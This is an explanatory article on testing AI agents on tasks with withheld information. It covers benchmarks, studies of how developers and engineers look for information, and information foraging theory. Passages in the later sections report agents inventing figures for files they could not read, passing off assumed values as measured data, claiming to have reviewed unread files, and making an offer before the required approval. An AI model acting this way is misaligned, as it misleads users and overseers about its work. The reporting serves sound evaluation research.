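# Evaluating AI agents on tasks where the needed information must be found first

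## Tasks that leave out information the solver needs

Some tests of AI agents deliberately leave out information that the task requires. The agent has to notice what is missing, find a document or person that can supply it, and decide when it knows enough to go ahead. Most agent tests provide all the information at the start and score only what the agent does with it, although ordinary office tasks rarely come with everything needed to do them.

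Suppose a manager asks an analyst to prepare a renewal offer for a client with 200 software licences. The price list in a company folder gives €50 per licence per month, and a competitor's website lists a similar product for €46. Some months ago, the client's account manager promised a 12% discount over the phone but didn't write it down. The right offer is therefore €44, but no document the analyst could open contains that price or mentions the discount.

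The analyst first has to decide what is missing, with little help from the request. Anyone would look for a price list, but only someone who knows that account managers promise discounts would think to check for one. Then the analyst has to decide where to look. Checking the folder and the website takes a few minutes, but asking the account manager takes up a colleague's time, and the analyst must first work out which colleague to ask. Finally, the analyst has to decide when to stop. They could check a second competitor, read two years of e-mail or ring the sales director, but at some point the likely improvement to the offer no longer justifies the time and effort. An analyst who stops too early might assume a customary 10% discount and send an offer of €45, which would be wrong but look sensible because it undercuts the competitor.

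An AI system can be tested by putting it in the analyst's place. An *agent* is a language model that takes a series of actions to complete a task, and a *tool* is any function it can call, such as a web search, a file reader, or a message to a colleague. The *harness* is the program that runs these calls and returns their results to the model, and a test of an agent always measures the model and harness together. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with rules for scoring them. An *episode* is one attempt at one task, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a "trial". The *pass rate* is the share of episodes whose final result meets the benchmark's criteria.

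Agents vary from run to run, so testers repeat each task, and the score depends on how they count successes. Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and pass^3 is the chance that all three do. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has a pass@3 of 98% and a pass^3 of 42%.

An *underspecified task* is one whose statement omits a fact or choice that the correct result depends on. The statement of the renewal offer task omits several.

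### Kinds of gap

A fact is *missing* when the task statement omits it, as with the discount. A request is *ambiguous* when it has more than one reasonable reading, as when "renewal" could mean one year or three. Information is *contradictory* when two statements cannot both be true, for example if a memo beside the price list promised existing clients a price of €48. *HIL-BENCH* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three categories for the gaps planted in its coding and database tasks.

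It is not obvious whether missing or ambiguous information does more harm. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning complete tasks into incomplete ones and compares different ways of doing so. Vague wording such as "the file" often led agents to make wrong assumptions with confidence, and the researchers suggest that deleting the information outright may make the gap easier to spot.

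Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, found the opposite on average, with lower success when information was missing than when it was ambiguous. They wrote 48 tasks in seven versions each: one complete, and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the complete version asks for a precise line count of a file, the version with an ambiguous goal asks for a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal names the file without asking for anything in particular. Success rates with missing and ambiguous information were 12.5% and 25.0% for goals, 19.4% and 27.8% for context, and zero and 33.7% for constraints.

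Part of this disagreement comes from the set-up. Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so an agent that noticed missing information and stopped to ask for it failed. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing every episode in which an agent asked with the same agent's average result on the complete task. On that estimate, missing goals do less harm than ambiguous ones, with 36.6% success against 31.6%, but missing context and missing constraints remain worse. The estimate favors asking because it assumes that one question gets the agent everything it needs.

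Gaps also differ in where the answer lies. The analyst can find the list price and the competitor's price, and can infer the currency from the client's last invoice, but only the account manager knows the discount, so the analyst has to ask. Asking for a price that is in the folder would waste the manager's time, and searching the folder for the discount would fail. Some benchmarks include only facts that can be found, such as BrowseComp, whose answers are on the open web but hard to reach.

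Testers cannot always tell by inspection which facts an agent could work out for itself. Pu and colleagues settle it by experiment. They delete a fact, run agents on the damaged task several times, and sort the task by what happens:

- *Outcome-critical*: no run succeeds.
- *Divergent*: some runs succeed, and the runs end in different states.
- *Benign*: every run ends in the same successful state, so the agents reliably filled the gap.

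They also discard cases where the deletion produced a different but clear task. For example, deleting the ages from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a request for all users. Of 233 damaged versions of office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign, and 18 had become new tasks.

These labels depend on the models that ran the trials, and a stronger model might infer what a weaker one could not. A fact labeled "outcome-critical" might also have been available without asking a person, in a file that the agents overlooked.

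### Running the same task with and without the facts

An agent may get a renewal offer wrong because it never learned of a discount, or because it knew of the discount and miscalculated. Most tests in this field separate these failures by running each task under two conditions. In the *full-information condition*, the agent receives every fact it needs at the start. In the *withheld-information condition*, the task and scoring are the same, but the agent has to find or ask for some of the facts. The difference between the pass rates measures failures to get the information rather than failures to solve the task. Careful testers add a third run in which the facts are withheld and the agent has no way to get them.

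Here are invented pass rates for two agents:

| | Facts supplied | Facts withheld, sources available | Facts withheld, no sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 45% | 10% |
| Agent B | 60% | 50% | 10% |

Agent A is better at solving the tasks, scoring 20 points higher than Agent B when both are given the facts. Agent B is better at finding the facts, because it loses only 10 points when it has to get them itself, while Agent A loses 35. A tester who ran only the middle condition would see Agent B five points ahead and not know why. The last column shows whether the tasks depend on the withheld facts. If the scores there had been 75%, the facts would hardly have mattered, because the agents could have guessed or inferred them.

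The share of the loss that an agent recovers is (W − N) / (F − N), where F is the pass rate with the facts supplied, W the rate with sources available and N the rate without sources. Agent A recovers 35 of 70 points, or 50%, and Agent B recovers 40 of 50, or 80%.

Pu and colleagues report a real case in this form. On 100 tasks that involve calling software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 had a pass@3 of 100% with complete statements, 47% with facts deleted, and 78% once it could put questions to a simulated user. By the formula, it recovered 58% of the loss. The 100% follows from the selection, because the researchers kept only tasks that this model, among others, had already solved at least once in three attempts. A second run with every fact supplied would probably have scored somewhat lower, so some of the apparent loss is likely due to chance.

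In AM-Bench, agents succeeded on 76.5% of complete tasks and on between zero and 33.7% of tasks with missing information. Nobody replied to questions, so these figures measure how much missing information hurts performance, but not how much agents could recover by asking. The zero came from tasks with missing constraints. Agents still finished 77.5% of these, about as many as with full information (77.0%), but every finished task broke a rule that the request no longer contained, so the zero reflects the scoring rule as much as the agents' behavior.

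### Where these tests came from

Tests for missing information are older than AI agents. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had annotators search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Over half of the questions were ambiguous. For example, the first *Harry Potter* film came out on 4 November 2001 if the question means the London premiere, and on 16 November if it means general release. Often the annotators could see the ambiguity only after reading the evidence, which is a problem for any system that decides at the outset whether a question is clear. A system in this test lists every answer, with a reworded question to match each one, without asking the user anything.

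*ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) describes ClariQ, a competition that tested how well systems ask clarifying questions. A system received a request such as "What is Fickle Creek Farm", rated from 1 to 4 how much it needed clarification, and picked a question from a prepared bank. The organisers then added that question and its recorded answer to the request and measured whether a search engine ranked documents better as a result. Each question was therefore scored by how much it improved the search, which is a simple version of the value of information. But each task was a single request, the automatic scoring did not penalise asking, and no long piece of work depended on the answer.

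Later agent benchmarks set long tasks but mostly did not withhold information the solver needed. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives agents 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. Scoring depends on the outcome, such as whether a post is now in the right forum. Agents had to look things up, such as the date of the last shampoo purchase, but the sites held the answers. The exception was a small group of impossible tasks, where the correct response was "N/A".

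When told to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Removing that instruction raised its overall success rate from 11.7% to 14.4% but lowered its success on the impossible tasks from 78% to 44%. The model is long out of date, but the trade-off between giving up too soon and continuing regardless still applies.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) collects 2,294 problem reports from open-source software projects. The model receives a report and the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines, and writes a change that hidden tests check. On the same problems, Claude 2 solved 1.96% when a search program chose which files it saw, and 4.8% when it received the files that the real fix had changed. Trimming those files to the lines around the fix raised the figure to 5.9%.

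The results also point to a weakness in the paired design. When the search program supplied more text, it included more of the right files, but Claude 2 did worse because the relevant lines were mixed in with more irrelevant ones. Searching can therefore make solving harder, so the gap between the two conditions doesn't measure only how hard the information is to find.

### Why a complete task cannot separate guessing from checking

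The people who maintained these benchmarks came to regard missing information as a defect. Anthropic advises that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench problems and flagged 38.3% as underspecified. One hidden test required an exact warning message that the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the agent could not see. OpenAI removed such problems but conceded that it had probably removed too many, since an objection from one of three reviewers was enough. In July 2026, OpenAI judged about 30% of a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, to be broken, partly because prompts left out requirements that nobody could reasonably infer.

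This policy is right for a test in which nobody can answer the agent's questions, because no skill would have produced that warning message. If the agent can ask someone who knows the message, however, the same gap becomes a fair thing to test. Whether an underspecified task is broken depends on whether the agent can reach a source for the missing fact.

A task that supplies all the information needed can't show whether an agent would look for it if it were missing. If the manager's request states the 12% discount, an agent that would have assumed a figure and an agent that would have called the account manager both write €44 and pass.

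If the score depends only on the final offer, an agent can still pass by guessing the withheld discount. Suppose four discounts are common and an agent picks one at random. It is right a quarter of the time, and then it scores the same as an agent that asked. Its chance of passing at least once in three tries (pass@3) is 58%, which looks respectable, but its chance of passing all three (pass^3) is under 2%. Testers therefore need withheld facts that are hard to guess, or a record of how the agent got its answer. A correct result that rests on facts the agent obtained is a *grounded result*.

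Scores on complete tasks can also be a poor guide to which system to choose. Among the five models that Huang and colleagues compared, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best on complete tasks. Averaged over the six damaged versions, they came fourth and fifth, at 17.0% and 13.6%, against 24.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Agents that stopped to ask for clarification got no reply, which might have lowered their scores, but the order of the five models stayed the same when the researchers credited each request with the result of a fully informed run.

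## How engineers and developers find information at work

A sensible way to choose which facts to remove from a test task is to look at what information skilled people lack in their ordinary work. The most detailed count of these gaps comes from software development. For *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams* (2007), Ko, DeLine and Venolia watched seventeen Microsoft developers for 90 minutes each. They asked the developers to treat the observer as a newcomer shadowing the job, so most explained their work without prompting. From their notes, the researchers identified each time a developer looked for information and sorted these instances into 21 questions.

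Venolia (2010), in *The Next IDE*, later gave counts for twenty of the questions. The count omits whether a developer's new code contained mistakes, which was also among the most common. These are the eight most frequent of the twenty:

| Question | Searches | Ended without an answer | Longest search | Developers who asked it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What have my coworkers been doing? | 43 | 14% | 11 min | 15 |
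| What code caused this program state? | 31 | 61% | 21 min | 11 |
| In what situations does this failure occur? | 27 | 41% | 49 min | 7 |
| What is the program supposed to do? | 27 | 15% | 21 min | 7 |
| How have resources I depend on changed? | 25 | 24% | 9 min | 10 |
| What code could have caused this behavior? | 22 | 36% | 17 min | 9 |
| How do I use this data structure or function? | 21 | 10% | 14 min | 9 |
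| Why was this code implemented this way? | 18 | 44% | 21 min | 6 |

The most common searches were mostly easy. Developers usually found out what their coworkers were doing from an alert, an e-mail or a visit to the next office. They did much worse when looking for causes and reasons. The 44% failure rate for finding out why code was written a certain way is probably too low, because five of those 18 searches were still going when the session ended. Of the 13 that finished, eight failed.

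Across the twenty questions, developers did not find the information in about 75 of 300 searches. They gave up permanently in only ten of these. In the other 65, they put the question aside and meant to come back to it.

Venolia counts 302 uses of information sources, and coworkers were the most frequent source, with 83 (27%). Software tools came next with 42, then bug reports and the developers' own knowledge with 30 each. Documentation accounted for 22 and written specifications for 16. Developers relied on coworkers most when they needed a judgment. They went to a coworker in 13 of 14 searches about the implications of a change and in 12 of 16 about whether a bug was worth fixing.

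In most cases, the knowledge behind a design existed only in somebody's head. One developer complained that his team wrote down what it had decided but never why. Two developers had design documents that answered some of their questions, but they still asked colleagues when they doubted the documents were accurate.

Ko and colleagues give several reasons why searches stalled. Sometimes the only person who knew was away, so the developer sent an e-mail and could not continue. Fifteen of the seventeen developers put off a decision because they lacked knowledge about the design. Bug reports left out details that developers needed to reproduce the failure, and one developer had to ask a tester nine time zones away to recreate a bug because nobody else had the right machine set-up.

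Other searches ended because the developer judged that going on wasn't worth it. Information foraging theory models this kind of decision. Developers looking for the cause of a failure often stopped at an explanation that satisfied them, because testing more ideas took a lot of effort. Ko and colleagues found no relationship between whether a search was deferred and whether its source involved people, which suggests that absent colleagues didn't cause most of the delays.

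These numbers are reliable only as orders of magnitude. One observer took notes by hand in each session, and one person sorted all the notes. Some visitors saw the observer and left without interrupting, so the real number of conversations was probably higher. Many of the teams were fixing bugs at the time, which raised the number of questions about failures. The researchers did not check whether the answers were right, so a successful search here means one that satisfied the developer.

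### People as a route to documents, and the reverse

Engineers outside software also move back and forth between people and documents. *The role of historical and contextual knowledge in enterprise search* (Lykke, Bygholm and colleagues, 2022) summarizes a review by the information scientist Morten Hertzum, who found that employees search for documents to find people and ask people to get documents. An engineer who finds an old report can ask its author, who may know which later report replaced it.

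Lykke and colleagues studied the internal search system of a biotechnology company with about 7,500 staff. Over four months in 2016, 5,854 employees made 288,363 searches, 59.5% of them for people. The share was 74% among top management and 56% in research and development.

Most employees who searched for people were probably looking up a colleague they already had in mind, rather than trying to find an expert. About 84% of the people searches used a colleague's initials and another 12% used a name, while job titles and job descriptions each made up less than 1%. A new employee or an agent wouldn't already know whom to ask.

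The researchers also surveyed 98 of the system's heaviest users and interviewed eight, who demonstrated 19 searches from their own work. These users tended to move from one item to the next using what they knew about the history of a product or project. They reported spending 37% of their search time in the company system, 29% in their own e-mail and files, 22% in outside sources such as Google, and 13% asking colleagues. The last figure isn't directly comparable to the 27% at Microsoft, which counts occasions rather than time, because asking a colleague a question can take only a minute. The survey also covered only heavy users of the search system.

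Wellings and Casselden (2019) surveyed 58 engineers and 57 scientists in the UK for *An exploration into the information-seeking behaviours of engineers and scientists*. The sources both groups used most were colleagues and documents inside their own organization, and their most popular tools were search engines and specialist databases. Wellings and Casselden do not generalize from 115 people, but the pattern agrees with the other two studies, which used quite different methods.

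People's search results are not a gold standard, though. Lykke and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which experienced employees searched for documents on their company's system. The best retrieved 75% of the highly relevant items, the average was 27%, and some found none. Many overestimated their search skills.

### People and agents on the same tasks

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded 48 freelance professionals and four agent set-ups doing the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. People and agents took mostly the same steps in the same order, but the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower.

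People and agents differed in how they handled information. People often opened a file partway through a task to check that it was right, and they reread the instructions during long tasks, which may have kept them from acting on a false assumption. Agents also checked some of their outputs, but they tended to work around sources they could not read. One agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet, could not read the images, and filled in plausible numbers without mentioning it. Another had trouble extracting numbers from company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports and used those instead. That might be harmless with public reports, but private ones would not be on the web.

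In one data-analysis task, an agent got stuck trying to find the right files in a set of folders, and giving it a description of how people did the task did not help. After a person collected the files, the agent produced a correct spreadsheet 68.7% faster than a person working alone. This is a single case, but as in the full-information condition, the agent could do the analysis once it had the right files.

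Wang and colleagues used models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-4o. Today's agents are much stronger, but they still sometimes invent data. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent combining the results of several feeding trials. A web tool reported that the numbers the agent wanted were in tables stored as images. The agent assumed a typical weight for the untreated animals, calculated the missing averages from it, and reported effect sizes with confidence intervals as if they came from measured data. The researchers call this kind of failure rare and note that some of the figures in the analysis were genuine.

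*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. People skip files too, so the misleading reports that followed are more worrying. Depending on the model, in 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs the agent either said it had reviewed everything or failed to mention the gap. Runs in which the agent overclaimed were also more likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted.

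Other comparisons favor the agents. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) reports a trial in which people and agents answered 30 questions from a large set of documents, once when given the right pages and once when they had to search the full set. People were generally slower and less accurate. They read the wrong line of a table, gave answers in the wrong units and made typing errors. The agents did best after someone converted the PDF files into text they could read easily, when they were about nine times as fast as people and had 64% higher relative accuracy. In both *OfficeQA Pro* and Wang and colleagues' study, the agents had trouble reading some files, which is a different problem from not finding them.

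The most recent comparison, *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), is closer to ordinary office life. It put agents in a simulated organization for one working day, with language models playing the coworkers. It also had 54 professionals do the same job, and graded people and agents by the same checks on 27 of the tasks. The average agent passed 26 percentage points more of the technical checks than the professionals. The agents' lead was 21 points on most checks that depended on other people, such as whose approval to get. Their lead was one point on keeping confidences and treating colleagues fairly, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

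These gaps probably make the agents look better than they should. The professionals were new to the company, worked on a clock that ran eight times faster than real time, and had none of the background knowledge that the biotechnology employees used to trace information. They also had help from an AI assistant on about two-thirds of their workdays, so the results don't cleanly compare people with machines.

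### Choosing gaps, sources and waiting times for a test

A question's frequency is a poor guide to its difficulty, so a test designer has to choose which to sample by. To predict how an agent will perform in everyday work, a test should include each kind of information gap about as often as it occurs there. Most of the gaps would then be easy, and strong agents would all score well. To distinguish between strong agents, it makes more sense to sample searches that failed. In Venolia's count, questions about what caused a program state made up about a tenth of searches but a quarter of failures. Reporting results separately for each kind of gap would serve both purposes.

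Asking workers which facts they usually lack is quick, but it can miss facts they often look for. When Ko and colleagues asked other developers to rate the importance of the questions, the developers considered knowing what coworkers were doing relatively unimportant, although it was one of the most frequent searches. The researchers suspect that people stop noticing a search that nearly always works.

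These frequencies are a poor basis for a test of accounting or nursing work, because the studies cover developers at one company, staff at another, and a small survey of engineers and scientists. The data were also all collected before workers had capable AI assistants. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) gives a newer list, based on 16 interviews, observations of eight developers and a survey of 50. It reports that people who build software around prompts have different information needs from those in the older studies. In Wang and colleagues' study, people used AI tools in about a quarter of their recorded workflows. A coding assistant can now probably explain in seconds how to use a function, but it can't retrieve the reason for a decision that nobody wrote down.

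Unwritten knowledge of this kind is the strongest reason to include people among the sources, as the benchmark PeopleJoin does with simulated colleagues. An agent that can only open files cannot ask anyone the questions that developers took to coworkers. Some of the files should also be outdated. Developers distrusted documents because many were out of date, and if every file in a test is correct, an agent has no reason to check one with a person. Including a file that the agent cannot read would also show whether it reports the problem or makes up the contents.

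In two of the cases that Ko and colleagues recorded, a developer put a question aside and a coworker later answered it by e-mail. An agent that did the same would fail many tests, because the episode ends when the agent stops working. To evaluate deferral fairly, a test needs a clock, delayed replies and other work for the agent to do while it waits.

*CoworkerBench* has such a clock. In one of its tasks, an agent running a television schedule had to move an advertiser's show and needed the sales manager's written approval before offering a replacement slot. The best agent that Barres and colleagues tested made the offer too early in two of its three attempts. In one of those attempts, it tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it. When models had more time to reason, failures to take a required action fell by 30%, but failures to hold back fell by only 10%.

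An agent that puts off every hard question would be useless, so deferring should earn credit only when the missing fact could change the result, its only source is unavailable, and acting on a guess would be worse than waiting. Suppose a client expects a renewal offer by Friday, and only the account manager, who is on a flight until the evening, knows the discount. The agent should leave a message and hold the offer. If the discount was in the folder all along, the agent should fail for waiting.

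## Information foraging theory and the decision to stop looking

Information foraging theory models a person looking for information as an animal looking for food. Both spend time and effort before they know what they will get, and do better the more they gain for that time and effort. It is based on optimal foraging theory, in which biologists predict how an animal feeds by working out which behavior brings in the most energy for the time spent. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, applied this approach to people using computers. They compared somebody searching a database to a wolf hunting prey, and somebody using a news filter to a spider waiting at its web.

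Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, developed the idea into a full theory. They assume that people, when they can, change their methods or their surroundings so as to gain valuable information faster. The rate of gain is

R = G / (B + W)

where G is the total value of the information gained, B is the time spent getting from one source to the next, and W is the time spent using the sources. In the 1995 study, value was simply the number of relevant documents collected. Putting a value on a single fact takes a separate calculation, because it depends on the decision the fact feeds into.

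The theory combines a model of how long to stay with a source, a model of which kinds of item to pursue, and a model of how people judge a source before opening it. Pirolli and Card treat the optimum as what would work best in a given environment, and they expect real people to settle for something good enough.

### How long to stay with a source

A *patch* is a group of items that are quick to move between once the searcher has reached them, such as a website or a folder. Patches usually yield less the longer the searcher stays. Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, a review written for Canadian military intelligence, gives two reasons: search engines put the best results first, and later documents tend to repeat earlier ones.

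Suppose a searcher gains g(t) from a source in t minutes and needs T minutes to reach the next one. If all sources are alike, the rate of gain is

R(t) = g(t) / (T + t)

The rate is highest where its derivative is zero, which happens when

g′(t) = g(t) / (T + t)

The left side is the current rate of gain, and the right side is the average rate, including travel time. The searcher should therefore leave when the current rate falls to the average. The biologist Eric Charnov published this rule in 1976 as the *marginal value theorem*. When sources differ in quality, the searcher should leave each one at the same current rate, which means staying longer in the richer ones.

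As an example, take g(t) = 10(1 − e^(−t/5)). The source holds ten useful facts, and the searcher finds them at two per minute to begin with and then more and more slowly. The current rate is 2e^(−t/5), and the condition for leaving becomes

5(e^(t/5) − 1) = T + t

This has no neat solution, but it is easy to solve numerically:

| Time to reach the next source | Leave after | Facts found by then | Average facts per minute |
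|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 1.0 min | 1.8 | 1.65 |
| 2 minutes | 3.9 min | 5.4 | 0.92 |
| 10 minutes | 7.5 min | 7.8 | 0.44 |

All three rows describe the same source and differ only in the distance to the next one, which determines whether the searcher should leave eight facts behind or two.

Small mistakes in when to leave a source lower the rate of finding facts only slightly. A searcher who stays 7.5 minutes when the next source is two minutes away still finds 0.82 facts per minute, 11% below the best possible rate. Evaluators therefore shouldn't give much weight to an agent leaving a minute early or late.

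Suppose the searcher finds an unusually poor source with four facts instead of ten and a starting rate of 0.8 per minute. If good sources are two minutes apart, the poor one is not worth starting, because even its first minute yields less than the average of 0.92 facts. If good sources are ten minutes apart, the poor one is worth searching for about three minutes.

Pirolli and Card used the model to suggest a change to Scatter/Gather, a program that sorted a large document collection into clusters. The program listed the titles in each cluster in no useful order, so a user found relevant ones at a steady rate and had no reason to leave a worthwhile cluster before the end. If it listed the most relevant titles first, users would find relevant ones faster and should leave the cluster sooner. A short visit can therefore result from a good search tool as well as from an impatient searcher.

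The theorem assumes that the searcher already knows the average rate, which real searchers have to estimate. Bryant describes experiments by Payne, Duggan and Neth in which people divided their time between two tasks. Their behavior best fitted a simple rule of allowing a certain amount of time and extending it a little after each success. The simulated agents in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), which gathered apples and could see only part of their surroundings, also came close to the theorem's optimum but stayed in patches too long.

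### Which kinds of item to pursue

The *diet* model covers the choice between kinds of item, using the same comparison with the average. Each kind has a *profitability*, its average gain divided by its handling time. The searcher ranks the kinds by profitability and works down the list, adding each kind only if its profitability is at least the rate available from the better kinds.

Bryant repeats Pirolli's example of a woman who runs a small business by e-mail. Each order earns her $10, and one junk message in a hundred saves her $10, so a junk message is worth 10 cents on average. Every message takes a minute to read. If an order arrives every four hours, orders alone bring in about 4 cents per minute, so reading junk mail at 10 cents per minute is worthwhile. If an order arrives every hour, orders bring in about 16 cents per minute, and she should ignore the junk.

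A kind of item that isn't worth pursuing, such as junk mail, doesn't become worth pursuing because there is a lot of it. The decision changes only when better items become scarcer or more common. For an agent with access to a company's files, the number of old newsletters in a folder is therefore no reason to read them.

The rule's weakness is that it works with averages. In the renewal offer example, two years of e-mail might have a very low average value and still contain the one message that mentions the discount. A searcher who knows which fact is missing can do better than the diet model by looking for signs of that fact.

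### Judging a source before opening it

*Information scent* is a searcher's estimate of what a source contains, based on what is visible from outside, such as a link's text, a title, or a few lines under a search result. When scent is poor, mistakes multiply with each click. A searcher looking for a page five clicks away opens five pages if every link is clear, but may open as many as 62 if the labels are so vague that the searcher follows two links from every page.

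Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, turned scent into a formula and built a computer model of a web user around it. The scent of a link L for a goal G is

IS(G, L) = Σᵢ (Bᵢ + Σⱼ Wⱼ Sⱼᵢ)

Here i indexes the words of the goal and j indexes the words of the link. In their example, the goal is to find medical treatments for cancer, and the link contains the words "cell", "patient", "dose" and "beam".

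- Bᵢ is how likely the goal word is to come up at all, before the user has seen the link. Fu and Pirolli set it to zero, because the goal stays the same throughout a task and Bᵢ would add the same amount to every link.
- Sⱼᵢ is the strength of association between a link word and a goal word. The researchers estimated it from how often the two words appear near each other in large collections of text. If "patient" and "medical" appear together 20 times as often as chance would predict, Sⱼᵢ is roughly the logarithm of 20, or about 3.
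- Wⱼ is the attention the user pays to a link word. It shrinks exponentially as the number of words grows, so a long link cannot build up a high score just by containing more words. After about 20 words, the total hardly changes.

The inner sum measures how strongly the whole link points to one word of the goal, and the outer sum adds these values over all the goal's words. The score doesn't use observations of the users whose behavior the model is meant to predict.

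The model then picks a link at random, with higher-scoring links more likely to be picked. The probability of clicking link n is e^(IS(n)/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the links on the page. The constant τ sets how noisy the choice is, and a smaller τ makes the model pick the top-scoring link more often. Fu and Pirolli set τ to 1.

SNIF-ACT 1.0, the first version of the model, scores every link on a page before choosing one. It leaves when the expected gain per minute from staying falls below the long-run average, which is the marginal value theorem applied to expected gains. SNIF-ACT 2.0 reads links one at a time and can click one that seems good enough without reading the rest. It becomes more likely to go back as the average scent of the links it has read falls below that of earlier pages, after allowing for a fixed penalty for going back. It estimates the long-run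 average from the pages users have already seen instead of assuming they know it in advance.

The first test had four participants who each did two tasks, although the abstract describes it as a study of eight subjects. One task was to find a set of posters for the film *Antz*, and the other was to find the date of a comedy group's show and a photograph of the group. The participants clicked 91 links. They chose the link that the model ranked highest 19 times and the second-ranked link 15 times. They chose the first link on the page only twice and the second link on the page three times.

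The evidence on leaving was much weaker. Average scent dropped just before people left a website, as the theory predicts, but there were few departures and the drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). Bryant writes in a review that scent strongly predicted when people left, which goes beyond what Fu and Pirolli found.

The second test used 74 people and 16 tasks on two websites, Yahoo's help pages and the internal site of PARC, the research center where Pirolli worked. After discarding sessions in which people used a search engine or never got past the home page, the researchers had 590 sessions. They put the model on each page that the users had visited and compared how often the users and the model chose each link. R² is the share of the variation in the users' choices that the model accounts for:

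| Model | Yahoo help pages | PARC internal site |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the page only | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| SNIF-ACT 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| SNIF-ACT 2.0 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

SNIF-ACT 2.0 fit users' decisions to go back to the previous page with an R² of 0.80 on the Yahoo pages and 0.73 on the PARC site. These are good fits, but users went back only 141 times in 590 sessions. The researchers also left out the 30% of pages with the fewest visits, where behavior was least regular, and adjusted one of the model's constants to fit the data.

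Fu and Pirolli then let the models browse on their own. On four of the PARC tasks, neither the users nor SNIF-ACT 2.0 ever found the right page. SNIF-ACT 1.0 found it in 7% to 24% of its runs, so it searched better than the users but imitated them less accurately. The researchers suspect that the right links were near the bottom of the pages, where only a model that reads everything would reach them.

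### What an evaluator can measure

An evaluator can use the theory to measure three things besides whether the final answer is right: the information gained per unit of effort, when the agent left each source, and how many sources it used. A test designer has an advantage over an ecologist because the designer decided where the withheld facts are. The designer can therefore see from the record of an episode when the agent found the last useful fact in a folder and how long it kept reading after that.

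West and Dragut (2026), in *PatchScout*, measured all three in a system that collects web pages on a theme, such as universities' support programs for autistic students. One language model writes search queries, another picks links to follow, and a third judges whether each page is relevant. A patch is the set of pages reachable from one query's results. With ten results, eight links per page and three steps of links, a patch contains about 5,850 pages. The system could visit only 10,000 pages in total, so it had to decide when to give up on a patch and write a new query.

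The researchers compared several rules for that decision. Here are four of them, tested on finding pages from 1,928 American universities and on finding 133 known autism programs:

| The system leaves a patch when | Visited pages that were relevant (universities) | Universities found | Autism programs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has read 50 pages | 62.3% | 16.1% | 30.8% |
| The yield so far is below a fixed threshold | 52.6% | 14.8% | 39.1% |
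| The yield so far is below the average of earlier patches | 73.1% | 2.4% | 31.6% |
| The expected yield of the best unopened links is below that average | 77.7% | 20.3% | 33.1% |

The rule in the third row looks most like the marginal value theorem, and it found the fewest universities. It kept the system in a single patch, centered on the University of Chicago's website, for 2,457 pages. Of these, 2,399 were relevant, because any page from a university counted, but they came from only 28 web domains. West and Dragut conclude that rules based on past yield keep a system too long in rich patches.

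I think the larger problem is what the system counted as gain.

Almost every page the system read on that site was relevant, so its current rate of gain stayed high, and the system would also have stayed there if it had followed the marginal value theorem. If it had counted new universities instead of relevant pages, its gain would have fallen to almost nothing early on, and it would have left under the same rule.

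Autism programs were hard to find, and many patches contained none, so the average yield of earlier patches fell almost to zero. Rules that relied on this average kept the system in useless patches too long. A fixed threshold worked best for this topic. No rule was best on every topic, but the decision of when to leave a patch clearly mattered. When the researchers made the system switch patches at random, the share of American law schools it found fell from 86.8% to 25.4%.

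### Where the theory may not fit AI agents

The marginal value theorem assumes that a searcher can be in only one place at a time, so time spent on one source can't be spent on another. An agent can open ten pages at once, and its main expense is *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model processes and that AI companies charge for. Suppose one agent reads 40 pages in parallel, using 200,000 tokens in one minute, and another reads 8 pages in turn, using 40,000 tokens in four minutes. If both find the same four facts, the first is four times as efficient per minute and the second is five times as efficient per token. An evaluator has to choose between these measures before using the theory to rank the agents.

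Token use also differs from reading time. A person can abandon a page after two lines, but an agent usually receives the whole page at once and is charged for all of it. In this respect, the agent resembles SNIF-ACT 1.0 more than a human reader. It may also be charged for the page repeatedly, because many harnesses send the full episode history to the model at every step. A 5,000-token page opened at step 3 of a 20-step episode then adds another 85,000 tokens by the end, although caching makes the repeats cheaper and some harnesses delete old pages.

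Moving to a new source, however, often takes an agent only a short search query. In the worked example, a searcher six seconds from the next source should leave after about a minute, having found fewer than two of the ten facts. An agent that skims many sources may therefore be searching well, even though a person who did the same would look careless.

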